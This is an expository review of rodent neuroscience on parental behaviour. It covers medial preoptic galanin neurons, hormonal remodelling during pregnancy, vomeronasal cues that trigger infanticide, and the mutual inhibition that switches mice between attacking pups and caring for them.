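# The neural circuitry of parental behavior and how innate drives target learned concepts

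## What parental behavior is, and why a drive needs a way to find its object

Parental behavior is what an adult animal does to keep young alive until they can manage on their own. Most newborn mammals would die without it. Neuroscientists have studied parental behavior chiefly in laboratory mice and rats. In the standard test, which takes a few minutes, an experimenter moves a mouse pup from the nest to a far corner of the cage. The isolated pup makes an ultrasonic pup call, too high for humans to hear. A mother carries the pup back in her mouth. A virgin female that has never looked after pups usually leaves it where it is, although the same call reaches her ears.

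McRae, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, gave each mouse ten such trials of two minutes. They classed a virgin as naive if she retrieved at most one pup in ten. Some of these females then lived with a mother and her newborn litter until they retrieved at least seven in ten, which took three to six days. By then they retrieved about as quickly as mothers did. Some virgin mice retrieve spontaneously, and the one-in-ten rule excluded them, so the contrast between naive and experienced females is somewhat cleaner here than among mice in general. Virgin mice also become maternal quickly. In *Wired for motherhood*, females that met pups only in daily sessions behaved much like mothers after about two sessions, whereas virgin rats need a full week.

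The cry by itself has a weaker effect than the whole pup. McRae and colleagues put mice in a Y-shaped arena with pup calls playing at one end and white noise at the other, and kept out the smell of pups. Over the first two minutes, the 18 mothers spent more time at the speaker playing the calls. The 14 naive virgins showed no preference, and the 13 experienced virgins didn't either, which surprised the team. But the three groups did not differ significantly from one another, and over ten minutes the mothers' preference disappeared too. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the sound alone briefly attracts mothers, but weaker evidence that it attracts them more than it attracts virgins.

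### The components of care and the animals that provide it

Much of the evidence on rodent care concerns retrieval because it is the easiest part to count. Observers also score grooming, in which the mother licks the pups, mostly around the anus and genitals; nest building, in which she pushes and pulls material towards the litter; and nursing. *Influence of Pre-reproductive Maternal Enrichment on Coping Response to Stress* separates ordinary nursing from crouching, where a rat mother stands over the whole litter with her back arched and her hind legs splayed, hardly moving.

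Defending the litter differs from other parental behaviors because its target is another adult. Rat mothers attack intruders most readily between the first and fifth day after birth, according to *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, a review that draws on the rodent work. *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit* (Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that female laboratory mice are not aggressive outside the nursing period. Virgin mice that spend time with pups develop the caring behaviors but not the aggression, the main finding of *Wired for motherhood*. Some maternal behaviors can therefore occur without the others.

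In most mammals only the mother provides care. Males contribute in about 3 to 5% of species, according to the review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026). Animals other than the parents provide care, called alloparenting, in 30 to 50% of species, but they do so regularly only in the 10 to 20% that breed cooperatively. Juvenile mice of both sexes look after younger siblings. As adults, virgin females often still care for pups, while virgin males typically attack them.

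Jamieson and Kohl infer from this spread that mothers, fathers and helpers probably share one underlying circuit, which hormones and experience bring into use in different ways. The inference is reasonable, and work in voles and oldfield mice supports it. But there are still few comparisons across species, and nobody knows yet whether the inference holds for mammals generally.

### The brain regions and the methods

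The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, body temperature, reproduction and other basic functions. Parental care depends on neurons in one part of it, the medial preoptic area (MPOA), in every mammal researchers have tested so far, including rats, mice, sheep and marmosets. The best-studied of these are galanin neurons, which make the peptide galanin.

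The amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, receives information about smells. Together with the neighbouring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, it influences whether an adult cares for a pup or attacks it. The auditory cortex's response to pup calls changes with experience. Signals from dopamine neurons in the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, reinforce whatever behavior brought the animal to the pup. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, helps turn a parental state into movements. It contains the periaqueductal gray, which is important for both retrieving pups and nursing posture.

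Claims like these rest on a few methods that support different conclusions. A lesion destroys a piece of tissue, while genetic ablation kills only neurons of a chosen type. If care disappears but the animal can still move and sense normally, the missing cells were necessary for care. In female rats, lesions of the MPOA stopped retrieval, grooming and nest building without causing gross faults in movement or perception.

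Researchers can also switch living neurons on or off. In optogenetics, they give chosen cells a light-sensitive protein and control them with precisely timed light from an optical fibre. In chemogenetics, they give the cells an engineered receptor and then inject a drug that acts on it, which works over minutes to hours. Silencing cells reversibly tests whether their activity is necessary for a behavior, and activating them tests whether it is enough to bring the behavior about. Chemogenetically activating a group of MPOA neurons that carry the calcitonin receptor made mice less likely to kill pups and more likely to care for them, and silencing these neurons disrupted maternal behavior.

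Recording shows when neurons are active. *Simultaneous Recordings of Neuronal Activities, Pup Calls, and Maternal Behaviors* reports auditory cortex neurons that respond reliably while nursing mice retrieve their pups. This is a correlation, so the activity could cause the retrieval, result from it, or be a response to something else that happens at the same moment.

Mapping with c-Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a burst of activity, is also correlational and much coarser in time, but it covers the whole brain. McRae and colleagues played pup calls to mice for half an hour, removed the brains 15 to 30 minutes later, made them transparent and counted the labelled cells in 215 regions. Testing so many regions makes it harder to detect an effect in any one of them. With 48 brains across six conditions, only two regions showed an effect of the animal's experience or of the sound that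 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are also often used without enough care. A brain area can be necessary for one way of finding pups without being necessary for parental care. In female mice, the left auditory cortex is necessary for finding pups efficiently by sound. Yet *From Mating to Milk Access*, a review of vocal communication in mice, reports that genetically deaf mothers build nests and retrieve their own pups as well as hearing mothers do. Experiments on rats in the 1950s similarly found that losing one sense made little difference to a mother's responses, while losing two or more made a large difference.

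Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. In male mice, weak stimulation of a set of inhibitory neurons in the amygdala made the animals groom pups, but stronger stimulation of the same neurons could make them kill pups. Jamieson and Kohl leave open whether a region counts as part of a "parental circuit" only if it is necessary or sufficient for care, or whether modulating care under some conditions is enough.

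### The problem of the learned object

An animal's genome is fixed at conception, but the animal learns to recognize much of what it responds to as a parent only later. A ewe, for example, learns the smell of her own lamb in the hours after its birth. Selection can favour ewes that look after their lambs, but genes cannot encode the smell of a particular lamb that does not exist yet. The genome is also too small to specify each of the brain's connections.

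The ewe acquires a learned representation, a pattern of brain activity that comes to stand for this lamb through experience. The question is how circuitry that develops from a fixed genome can attach value to a pattern that forms only after learning, rather than to any of the thousands of others in the same brain.

Shamash (2020) argues in *Instinct and learning* that genetically encoded behavior cannot deal with situations unique to one individual's experience. The essay also suggests a way around this limit, because inborn tendencies can start and steer learning. Newborn babies, for example, prefer to look at face-like patterns over scrambled ones, which gives them practice with real faces. A crude inborn preference can thus direct an animal's attention to the right object, but this does not explain how value is transferred from the crude cue to the detailed concept the animal learns.

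To work, a drive needs a way to pick out its object, a valence, and actions that suit the object. Valence means that the brain treats the object as good, something to approach, or as bad, something to avoid or attack. The psychologist William McDougall divided instinct in a similar way in 1908, defining it as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, to feel a particular excitement on perceiving them, and to act towards them in a particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), which quotes the definition, adds that McDougall expected experience to modify both what sets off an instinct and what the animal then does.

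Experiments can separate these parts of a drive, which is the best reason to distinguish them. For example, a pup's valence can change while the pup stays the same. *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset* (Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell, 2024) describes the start of care in rodents as a shift from finding pups aversive to finding them attractive. Oxytocin, a peptide from the hypothalamus that acts as a hormone in the body and a signal in the brain, contributes to that shift.

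Parental actions can fail separately. In nursing rats, damage towards the front of the periaqueductal gray disrupts retrieval, while damage further back reduces the arched nursing posture and alters defence. Female rats will also press a lever to get access to pups. Their ancestors never encountered levers, so the value of a pup cannot be tied to a fixed list of inborn movements. The object of parental behavior also varies. Mouse mothers retrieve pups that are not their own, so for retrieval the object is something like "a pup", whereas the ewe remembers one particular lamb.

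### Innate releasing mechanisms and Lehrman's objection

The simplest account of how a drive finds its object is that the brain has an inborn template of that object. Ethologists, the biologists who founded the modern study of animal behavior in Europe around the Second World War, used the term "innate releasing mechanism" for a system that compares what the animal perceives with such a template and triggers a ready-made response if the match is good enough.

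A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Evolution, Environment, and Behavior*, describes an experiment by Bryan Kolb and Arthur Nonneman. They let six-week-old kittens get used to a room and then showed them a flat picture of an adult cat in the arched Halloween posture. The kittens raised their fur, arched their backs and bared their teeth, and some hissed. A scrambled version of the same picture had no effect. The kittens had known no adult cat except their mother, and the experimenters had no reason to think she had ever threatened her kittens this way.

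A template of this kind could work for anything that looks, sounds or smells much the same in every generation, but it could not contain the smell of a particular lamb. If releasing mechanisms play a part in parental care, they must either respond to features that all young of the species share or work together with learning.

The word "innate" also poses a difficulty, which the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman set out in a 1953 critique of Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology. Lorenz and his colleague Niko Tinbergen had called a behavior innate if it was stereotyped, typical of the species, and developed fully formed in animals raised in isolation with no chance to practise. They tested for this mainly with deprivation experiments, such as raising a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its species' song, then listening to what it sang the following spring.

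Lehrman accepted that inexperienced animals show species-typical behavior but disputed the conclusions others drew from it. An isolated animal still has a body, an embryonic history and some kind of surroundings. Newly hatched chicks peck without instruction, but the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced the movements of pecking to ones the embryo makes inside the egg. Calling pecking innate ends the investigation before it reaches those origins. A deprivation experiment can show only that the particular experience it removed was unnecessary for the behavior.

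Tinbergen largely came to agree, and by 1963 thought it "heuristically harmful" to apply the word "innate" to behavior. Lorenz made a different concession in 1965, proposing that no trait is innate in itself, but that some of the information that fits a trait to its environment comes from ancestors through natural selection and some comes from the individual's own life. For example, ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will press on the ground, which reflects inherited information, while a worker's palms become callused through that person's own work.

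This is a useful way to divide up the ewe's problem, because selection can pass down information about what all lambs have in common, but not about the smell of a particular lamb. It does not answer Lehrman's objection, though, because knowing that information came from ancestors does not explain how it ends up in a working circuit.

Lehrman's point applies both to the kitten experiment and to laboratory evidence on parental care. The kittens had spent six weeks with a mother and littermates, so the experiment rules out little besides earlier experience of the threat posture. A "naive" virgin mouse has never cared for pups, but she was once a pup in a litter. Lehrman's argument still allows us to call a circuit an innate detector if it develops under the genome's direction and responds to a simple cue without the animal first learning that cue. Anyone who claims to have found one should say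 which experience the animal lacked and, ideally, how the circuit developed.

Jamieson and Kohl describe a preprint in which young mice abruptly begin to care for pups between the 14th and 15th day of life, even without earlier social experience or ovarian hormones. At the same time, microglia, the brain's immune cells, prune connections onto neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA).

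## The hypothalamic neurons that produce parental care in mice

In the 1970s, Michael Numan showed that female rats stop caring for pups after damage to the MPOA, work that Miyamichi (2024) calls pioneering in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*. Conversely, according to Jamieson and Kohl, electrical stimulation of the MPOA, or a local dose of the hormones estradiol or prolactin, can bring out maternal-like behavior in virgin females and in males.

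The effects of MPOA lesions vary between species. In *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, marmosets with lesions in the central MPOA tolerated infants less but retrieved them about as quickly as before. Silencing the corresponding neurons in mice greatly delays retrieval. The marmoset lesions may have missed the cells that matter for retrieval. Or marmosets may retrieve a screaming infant partly because the noise is unpleasant, a reaction that may depend on another region, such as the amygdala.

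Lesions also can't show which neurons in the MPOA produce parental care, because they destroy those neurons along with others that influence mating, body temperature, thirst and sleep.

### How researchers found the galanin neurons

Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, used c-Fos to look for the neurons that produce parental care. They gave pups to virgin females, fathers and virgin males. The MPOA contained many active cells in the females and fathers, which cared for the pups, but not in the virgin males, which attacked them.

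Mating also activates the MPOA, so the team checked whether it activates the same cells as parental care. Newly made c-Fos RNA sits in a cell's nucleus and later moves into the rest of the cell, so a single brain slice can show which neurons were active in an earlier episode and which in a later one. About 70% of the labelled cells were active in both episodes when males repeated the same behavior, but only 20 to 30% were when males cared for pups in one episode and mated in the other.

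The team then compared the active cells with a series of genetic markers, and galanin was the best match. It was present in 38% of the active MPOA cells in virgin females, 44% in mothers and 33% in fathers. In virgin males that attacked pups, the overlap between galanin and active cells was no greater than chance.

Galanin is only a rough marker for the neurons involved in parental care. Most of the cells active during care did not make galanin, and only about a quarter of the galanin neurons in females, and 17% in fathers, were active. The galanin population is rich in parenting-related cells, but many of its neurons may do something else.

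### What happens without them, and when they are switched on

To test whether care depends on galanin neurons, Wu and colleagues injected the MPOA with a virus that made these neurons produce part of the diphtheria toxin, which killed about 60% of them. Galanin neurons in neighbouring regions survived.

Compared with 15 controls, 15 virgin females that had lost more than half of these galanin neurons retrieved fewer pups, crouched over them less, built less nest and spent less time on care overall. Many also attacked the pups. They groomed pups less, but not significantly (P = 0.12), so the paper's summary that ablation affected every major aspect of care is slightly too strong. Across 23 virgin females, the number of surviving galanin neurons correlated moderately (0.46) with time spent caring for pups.

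Losing galanin neurons impaired care at least as clearly in parents. Control mothers retrieved all four of their test pups, while most mothers that had lost over half of their galanin neurons failed to retrieve. Three weeks after mating, 2 of 14 males with such losses cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 controls. None of these mothers or fathers attacked pups, so something other than galanin neurons must suppress aggression in animals that have mated.

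Wu and colleagues killed about 70% of a different group of MPOA neurons in males, those that make the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase, and parenting did not change. This is good evidence that the effect on parenting depends on the type of cell lost rather than just the amount of damage to the MPOA. The males without galanin neurons moved about and fought other males normally, but they mounted females later and for less time, so the loss was not confined to parenting.

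For the opposite test, the team made galanin neurons sensitive to light in six virgin males and switched on the light whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light on and in 18 of 19 with it off. The statistical test assumes independent trials, and these were not fully independent because they came from only six animals, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a difference. With the light on, the males also groomed the pups, often at length. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* later confirmed that activating these neurons drives care in male mice.

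But grooming was the only parental behavior the light produced. In eight fathers, it increased grooming and reduced crouching. Galanin neurons are therefore necessary for much more of parental care than a laser can produce by activating them all at once. Wu and colleagues suggest that other parts of care may need a more natural pattern of activity, or other neurons active at the same time.

### Inputs from across the brain and separate outputs

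In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) used a modified rabies virus to identify the cells that send direct input to galanin neurons. The virus infects the galanin neurons, then travels backwards across a single synapse and labels the cells it reaches. The labelled cells lay in more than 20 brain areas, including regions that process pheromones, reward and emotional states. About 20% were in the MPOA itself.

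The galanin neurons had largely the same inputs in males and females, but different inputs were active in mothers, fathers and virgin females. Some inputs from reward regions were active during care in mothers and fathers but not in virgin females. Inputs from the pheromone pathway were active in fathers and virgin females but not in mothers. All three groups can therefore show similar care while their galanin neurons receive rather different signals.

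Galanin neurons also project to about 20 areas. Few of these neurons send substantial branches to more than one area, so they form largely separate pools. Kohl and colleagues studied three of these pools in detail. One projects to the periaqueductal gray, one to the medial amygdala, and one to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose dopamine neurons are important for motivation and learning. The team recorded each pool during care, then used light to activate or silence its projections. To measure how much a mouse wanted to reach pups, they put a barrier in the cage that it had to climb.

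| Target of the pool | Activity during care | Effect of activating it | Effect of silencing it in virgin females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray | Rose during pup grooming | More grooming in both sexes, fewer attacks on pups by virgin males, no change in barrier crossing | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area | No significant change; weak responses on entering the nest in 4 of 12 mice | More barrier crossing in both sexes, no change in how they treated pups | Less barrier crossing |
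| Medial amygdala | Rose during most parts of care | Less fighting between males, less sniffing of a male intruder by females | No effect on contact with an intruder |

Activating the projection to the ventral tegmental area made virgin males climb the barrier more often, but they still attacked the pups on the other side. The drive to reach a pup and the choice between grooming and attacking it thus depend on different projections. The evidence for the projection to the medial amygdala is weaker. Activating it reduced interest in other adults, but silencing it had no measurable effect. Its activity may already be low in virgin females, which would leave little to silence.

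The grooming pathway probably works by removing inhibition. About 90% of galanin neurons are inhibitory, and in the periaqueductal gray they connect to other inhibitory neurons. When galanin neurons fire, they suppress those cells, so the neurons that those cells normally inhibit can fire more. Consistent with this, a drug that blocks inhibition in the periaqueductal gray makes animals lick and groom pups more.

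Kohl and colleagues compare this arrangement to the spinal cord, where separate pools of neurons control different phases of walking. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that researchers already knew of this kind of architecture but had never described it in such detail for parental behavior.

### Other cell types, and whether the neurons encode a state

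Researchers have also identified parenting neurons in the MPOA by two other genes, *Esr1*, which encodes an estrogen receptor, and *Calcr*, which encodes the calcitonin receptor. *Esr1* neurons become more active as a mouse approaches a pup, before it begins to retrieve, and activating them with light makes the mouse retrieve pups. *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors* summarizes the earlier work as linking *Esr1* neurons to retrieval and galanin neurons to grooming.

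That division can't be quite right, because these populations largely overlap. About 80% of galanin neurons also express *Esr1*. Among *Calcr* neurons in mothers, 70 to 85% express *Esr1* but only about 20% express galanin. When researchers sorted MPOA cells by all the genes they express, the galanin and *Esr1* groups each contained about a dozen types. Miyamichi regards the *Calcr* neurons as the most clearly defined parenting population so far. Nobody had yet worked out how these genetic types correspond to the pools that Kohl and colleagues defined by where the neurons project.

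Jamieson and Kohl suggest that galanin neurons may primarily represent an internal state rather than particular actions. Such a state would be a little like hunger, which makes a range of related actions more likely without determining which comes next. This would explain why killing the neurons impairs so many parts of care. It also fits recordings in which the galanin population as a whole was active while mice sniffed, groomed and retrieved pups and carried them into the nest.

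But the same recordings showed no rise during crouching or nest building, when a parental state should presumably continue, and the pool that projects to the periaqueductal gray was active specifically during grooming. The recording method sums light from many cells and detects quick changes best, so it could have missed a slow shift in background activity. The state account is therefore plausible but not yet established. The two views may also be compatible, if the population as a whole represents a state and individual pools turn it into actions.

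### Which features of a pup reach these neurons

In experiments by Frank Beach and Julian Jaynes in the 1950s, rat mothers' behavior was largely unaffected until they had lost at least two senses. The results suggest that a mother recognizes a pup from several cues, any of which can partly substitute for another. Rodents also use these cues at different distances. Calls and airborne smells help an adult find the pup, while touch and chemicals that require contact matter once the adult reaches it.

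The senses are only partly interchangeable. Jamieson and Kohl note that disrupting the main olfactory system in mice impairs maternal behavior, especially pup retrieval, and that numbing the area around a rat's mouth also impairs retrieval. How well one sense can substitute for another depends on the species and on which part of care the experimenter measures.

The cues partly converge in the MPOA. In mother mice, pup smell and pup calls together activated more cells there than either did alone. But at least one output of the galanin neurons is more selective. Carta, Arora and colleagues (*Sex-specific hypothalamic neural projection activity drives caregiving in mice*, 2025) studied the projection to the perifornical area, a nearby part of the hypothalamus that contains neurons opposing care. In females, this projection responded to live pups and pup smell, but not to recorded calls or objects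 resembling pups.

This suggests that smell has more direct access to that projection than sound does, though galanin neurons with other projections may still respond to calls. One indirect route for calls runs through the thalamus to the hypothalamic neurons that make oxytocin, but Kohl and colleagues found that these neurons rarely connect directly to galanin neurons. Inputs from the same region came much more often from neurons that make vasopressin, a related peptide. Touch has a shorter route, because thalamic neurons that respond to suckling in rats also project to galanin neurons.

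### How pregnancy prepares the circuit

First-time mothers do not seem to need to learn from pups before these neurons respond properly. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari, Monaca and colleagues, 2023) showed that much of the change in parental behavior happens before birth. Virgin females took nearly eight minutes on average to retrieve a pup. By day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before giving birth, females took about 40 seconds. Females without ovaries showed no such change over a similar period.

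Virgin female mice's slowness to retrieve pups also helps explain why studies disagree about how maternal they are. Wu and colleagues watched for up to half an hour and describe virgin females as spontaneously maternal. Many of those mice would count as non-retrievers in the two-minute trials that McRae and colleagues used.

Some of the pregnant females had met pups repeatedly, so practice could have contributed. To rule this out, Ammari and colleagues also tested females that met pups for the first time on day 18, and they too were more parental than virgins. This is some of the best evidence in mice that effective care can appear without earlier experience of caring for pups.

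The ovarian hormones estradiol and progesterone cause this by acting directly on galanin neurons. The team deleted the receptor for one hormone or the other, either throughout the MPOA or only in its galanin neurons. Virgins lacking either receptor behaved normally towards pups, but pregnancy no longer improved their retrieval or crouching. The mice remained impaired even after giving birth.

Recordings in brain slices showed that estradiol lowers the neurons' resting activity but makes them fire more readily when excited. Progesterone makes them grow more dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses form, and receive more excitatory inputs. Deleting the estrogen receptor prevented only the changes in firing, and deleting the progesterone receptor prevented only the increases in spines and inputs. The neurons' excitability returned to normal soon after the mice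 gave birth and their resting activity within about a month, but the additional synapses remained.

In live mice, fewer galanin neurons were active in late pregnancy, but they responded to pups faster and more selectively. A statistical classifier could use the activity of these neurons to distinguish pups from other stimuli better than it could when the females were virgins. The team recorded the same females at each stage, so the females had already met pups before the late-pregnancy recordings, and that experience may have contributed to this particular result.

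The receptor deletions show that the changes in these neurons are necessary for maternal behavior. *Signal to nurture*, the Francis Crick Institute's summary of the work, describes them as sufficient to promote it, which the deletions do not show. No one knows where the additional inputs come from, but Ammari and colleagues think they may carry sensory information about pups. If so, progesterone strengthens a connection between pup cues and parental drive before the female has any pups to learn from.

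Other hormones act on this circuit. Prolactin excited 11 of 13 galanin neurons in slices from virgin males, and deleting its receptor in the MPOA abolishes maternal care in mice but not milk production. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, found a nearby group of neurons active only in nursing mothers. These neurons act upstream of a preoptic population involved in parenting in both sexes, and stimulating them made virgin females more caring.

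### Care in two-week-old mice

Pregnancy can't be what first creates the circuit, since young mice care for pups too. *Overnight circuit remodelling drives juvenile alloparental care*, the 2025 preprint on the sudden onset of care between days 14 and 15, examined the galanin neurons before and after the change. The neurons began to respond specifically to pups when the mice began to care for them. Silencing these neurons chemogenetically abolished the juveniles' care, so the same neurons seem to be necessary at two weeks old and in adulthood.

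At this age, microglia prune the inputs to galanin neurons, leaving those inputs sparser and more adult-like. When the researchers eliminated the microglia, this rewiring did not occur and the mice did not show parental care.

This partly provides what Lehrman asked for, because it describes a developmental process rather than just calling a behavior innate. The phrase "without prior social experience" needs qualifying, because these mice, like the naive virgins, had been pups themselves and so had some exposure to the smell of young mice. The result suggests that a mouse doesn't need to practise care or watch others provide it, but it is weaker evidence that the mouse needs no experience of how pups smell.

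### Is there a dedicated parenting circuit?

When Kohl and colleagues published their wiring diagram, Scientific American described the galanin neurons as a "parenting command center" in a hub-and-spoke network. Several findings support a version of this idea. Care and mating activate largely different cells in the medial preoptic area. Killing galanin neurons disrupts care, while killing another type of neuron does not. Virgin females, mothers and fathers all use galanin neurons when they care for pups.

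Jamieson and Kohl ask whether care might instead come from more general social circuits that the brain also uses for mating, fighting and helping other adults. Killing galanin neurons impaired mating in males, and activating them reduced fighting. *Esr1* neurons also contribute to mating and to torpor, a state of lowered body temperature and activity. Some MPOA neurons that are active during care are also active when a mouse helps another adult. Logeman and colleagues found that male hormones alter the preoptic parenting neurons in a way that promotes attacks on pups, so a single population can support opposite behaviors in different animals. Galanin neurons in the wider preoptic area also affect sleep, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*.

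Some of this overlap may come from the genetic markers used to label the neurons. If each marker covers about a dozen cell types, killing every cell that carries it could easily affect several behaviors, even if each type controlled only one. To settle this, researchers would need to track the same individual neurons while an animal parents, mates and fights. Current evidence suggests that the population is specialized for care but also contributes to other behaviors.

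A shared circuit can still be inborn, so whether it develops without learning is a separate question. Virgin males groomed pups when light activated these neurons, so the grooming movements and the pathway that triggers them existed before fatherhood. Valence also seems partly inborn, since activating one type of neuron was enough to replace attack with grooming. Detecting pups may not require earlier contact with them, since females that first met a pup in late pregnancy cared for it readily. Smell is the best candidate for an inborn cue to these neurons, and the case for pup calls is much weaker.

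## How the same pup can trigger attack or care

A male mouse that has never mated will often kill a pup that a father would carry back to the nest. Akst reports in *The Infanticidal-to-Paternal Switch* that males often kill pups they encounter unless they mated about three weeks earlier. Mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so males stop attacking around the time their own pups could be born.

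The change is gradual. *Peripheral oxytocin injection modulates vomeronasal sensory activity and reduces pup-directed aggression* compared males that had lived with a female for 2, 7, 15 or 22 days and found that fewer attacked pups the longer they had lived with her. The effect seems to last for a while after a male leaves the female, but the paper mentions, without showing its own data, that males attack again after two months of isolation.

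Nautilus' *Sex Changes the Brains of Male Mice* describes a cluster of neurons in mated males that was active only while the males lived with their mates. The researchers suspect that it helps suppress infanticide. Its activity can't fully explain why mated males don't attack pups, because they still tolerate pups for some time after they are separated from their mates.

In *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that only 39% of virgin males from a common laboratory strain attacked pups, while 56% ignored them. Three days after their mates gave birth, all the fathers retrieved pups, though the pups were unfamiliar and unrelated to them. A father therefore seems to spare pups because he has recently mated and lived with a female, not because he recognizes them as his own.

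Miyamichi gives two evolutionary reasons for infanticide. Killing another male's pups removes competitors for food and space. It can also let the killer mate with their mother sooner, since nursing usually suppresses her reproductive cycle.

### The features that provoke an attack

Attacks by virgin males depend on the vomeronasal organ, a set of chemical sensors in the nasal septum that mainly detects substances a mouse picks up by contact. In *Behavioral Transition from Attack to Parenting in Male Mice*, Tachikawa, Yoshihara and Kuroda (2013) surgically removed the organ from virgin males, which then stopped attacking pups and began to care for them. Wu and colleagues found the same in virgin males with a genetic defect in vomeronasal sensing. Removing the organ from fathers did not affect their care, according to the Society for Neuroscience (2013).

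A virgin male can therefore detect a pup and care for it without vomeronasal signals, which normally make him attack. The vomeronasal organ affects other social behaviors in a similar way. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015) describes females without one that worked, which produced the ultrasonic songs males use to attract mates.

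*Multisensory Logic of Infant-Directed Aggression by Males* (Isogai, Wu and colleagues, 2018) investigated which features of a pup provoke the attack. Virgin males attacked dead pups, so they don't need the pup's calls, warmth or movement, and they attacked in complete darkness, so they don't need to see it. The team then swabbed silicone dummies with extract from pups' salivary glands, urine from adult males, or a salt solution as a control.

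The 15 males attacked a pup-shaped dummy for longer when it carried pup saliva than when it carried the salt solution, which provoked only a low level of attack. Adult male urine, which provokes fights between adult males, did not have the same effect as saliva. But saliva alone was not enough. Males did not attack a saliva-coated brick about the size of a pup, or a "blob" that had a pup's curved head and body but no legs. When the team added legs and a tail to the brick, males attacked it, though less than they attacked the pup-shaped dummy.

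The legs and tail thus seem to matter more than the outline of the body. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Neuroscientists uncover sensory switches controlling infanticide and parental behaviour in mice* (2018) reports that males reacted only to the most realistic shapes, but a brick with legs does not closely resemble a pup. The males probably detect the legs by touch, since they attack in the dark and investigate pups closely with their snouts. Dead pups still provoked faster and longer attacks than the best dummies, so the dummies lacked some of the relevant cues.

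Isogai and colleagues also found seven vomeronasal receptors that respond to pups, which together accounted for 92% of the vomeronasal neurons that pups activated. None was specific to pups, as each also responded to chemicals from adult males or females. The chemicals included a salivary protein that pups and adult females both make, and hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The team deleted the genes for two of the receptors and found that both contribute to attacks, although *Neural basis for pheromone signal transduction in mice* describes them as only partially required.

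So no single receptor detects pups. The male's brain must combine the feel of a small body that has legs and a tail with chemicals that are common to pups and adults. The ability to detect this combination may be innate, but the males had grown up among littermates and could have learned some of these features.

A mouse's reproductive state also affects how strongly its nose responds to pups. Tachikawa and colleagues found that contact with pups did not activate the vomeronasal neurons of fathers. *Detection of pup odors by non-canonical adult vomeronasal neurons* describes an unusual group of vomeronasal neurons that respond strongly to pups in virgin males but not in parenting adults. A father may therefore tolerate pups partly because he no longer detects some of the chemicals that used to provoke him.

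The brain can also process the same signal differently depending on the animal's state. *Hemoglobin in the blood acts as a chemosensory signal* found that hemoglobin produced a signal in the medial amygdala of both male and female mice. But it activated one part of the hypothalamus only in nursing mothers, which then dug and reared up more.

It is less clear how vomeronasal signals lead to an attack. They pass through the medial amygdala, and Jamieson and Kohl note that male rats that would otherwise kill pups care for them when this region is damaged. The medial amygdala connects to hypothalamic regions involved in other kinds of aggression, but there is no direct evidence yet that attacks on pups use those connections.

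### Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other

In 2023, Long Mei, Dayu Lin and colleagues at New York University published a study of how the brains of female mice switch between attacking pups and caring for them. Virgin females of many laboratory strains rarely attack pups, so the team used Rockland-Swiss mice, whose virgin females often do.

According to NYU Langone Health, the team identified brain regions connected to the MPOA, then stimulated seven of them in live mice to see which would cause an attack. The most promising was the principal nucleus of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. Blocking it with a chemical prevented infanticide nearly 100% of the time. Activating it made both virgins and mothers attack within a second and kill pups in nearly all trials, though they rarely attacked other adults.

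The neurons responsible express *Esr1*, as many parenting neurons in the MPOA do. Miyamichi describes experiments in which researchers activated the axons of one of these two groups in brain slices while recording from the other. Each group directly inhibited most of the recorded cells in the other.

The team then tested these connections in live mice. Activating the connection from the bed nucleus to the MPOA made virgin females attack pups, while silencing it suppressed attacks. Activating the reverse connection suppressed attacks, and silencing it led to infanticide. Recordings showed that the bed nucleus neurons were active during hostile investigation and attack, and the MPOA neurons during retrieval.

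Mutual inhibition between the neurons that promote attack and those that promote care can turn a small difference in their activity into a clear choice. If the attack neurons are slightly more active when a female meets a pup, they inhibit the care neurons, which then inhibit the attack neurons less, so the attack neurons become even more active. The same process can favour care. This would help explain why a mouse usually either attacks a pup or looks after it, rather than doing both.

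In mothers, the MPOA neurons became easier to excite and the bed nucleus neurons harder to excite, so the same pup is more likely to trigger care. New mothers tended not to attack pups, even those that weren't their own. This shift is reversible, however. According to *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, activating the bed nucleus neurons with light triggered infanticide in nursing females, and maternal behavior returned to normal when the light went off.

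This is strong evidence for a switch in female mice, because the team manipulated both groups of neurons and the connections between them, and recorded both groups during natural behavior. The experiments are less informative about what makes the neurons more or less excitable. Both groups have estrogen receptors, but the receptors' role in the bed nucleus was uncertain as of Miyamichi's 2024 review.

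Citing newer work led by Mei, Jamieson and Kohl report that the same two groups of neurons have opposing effects in male mice. In males, though, silencing the bed nucleus neurons also suppresses mating and other aggression, so these neurons are not specific to infanticide.

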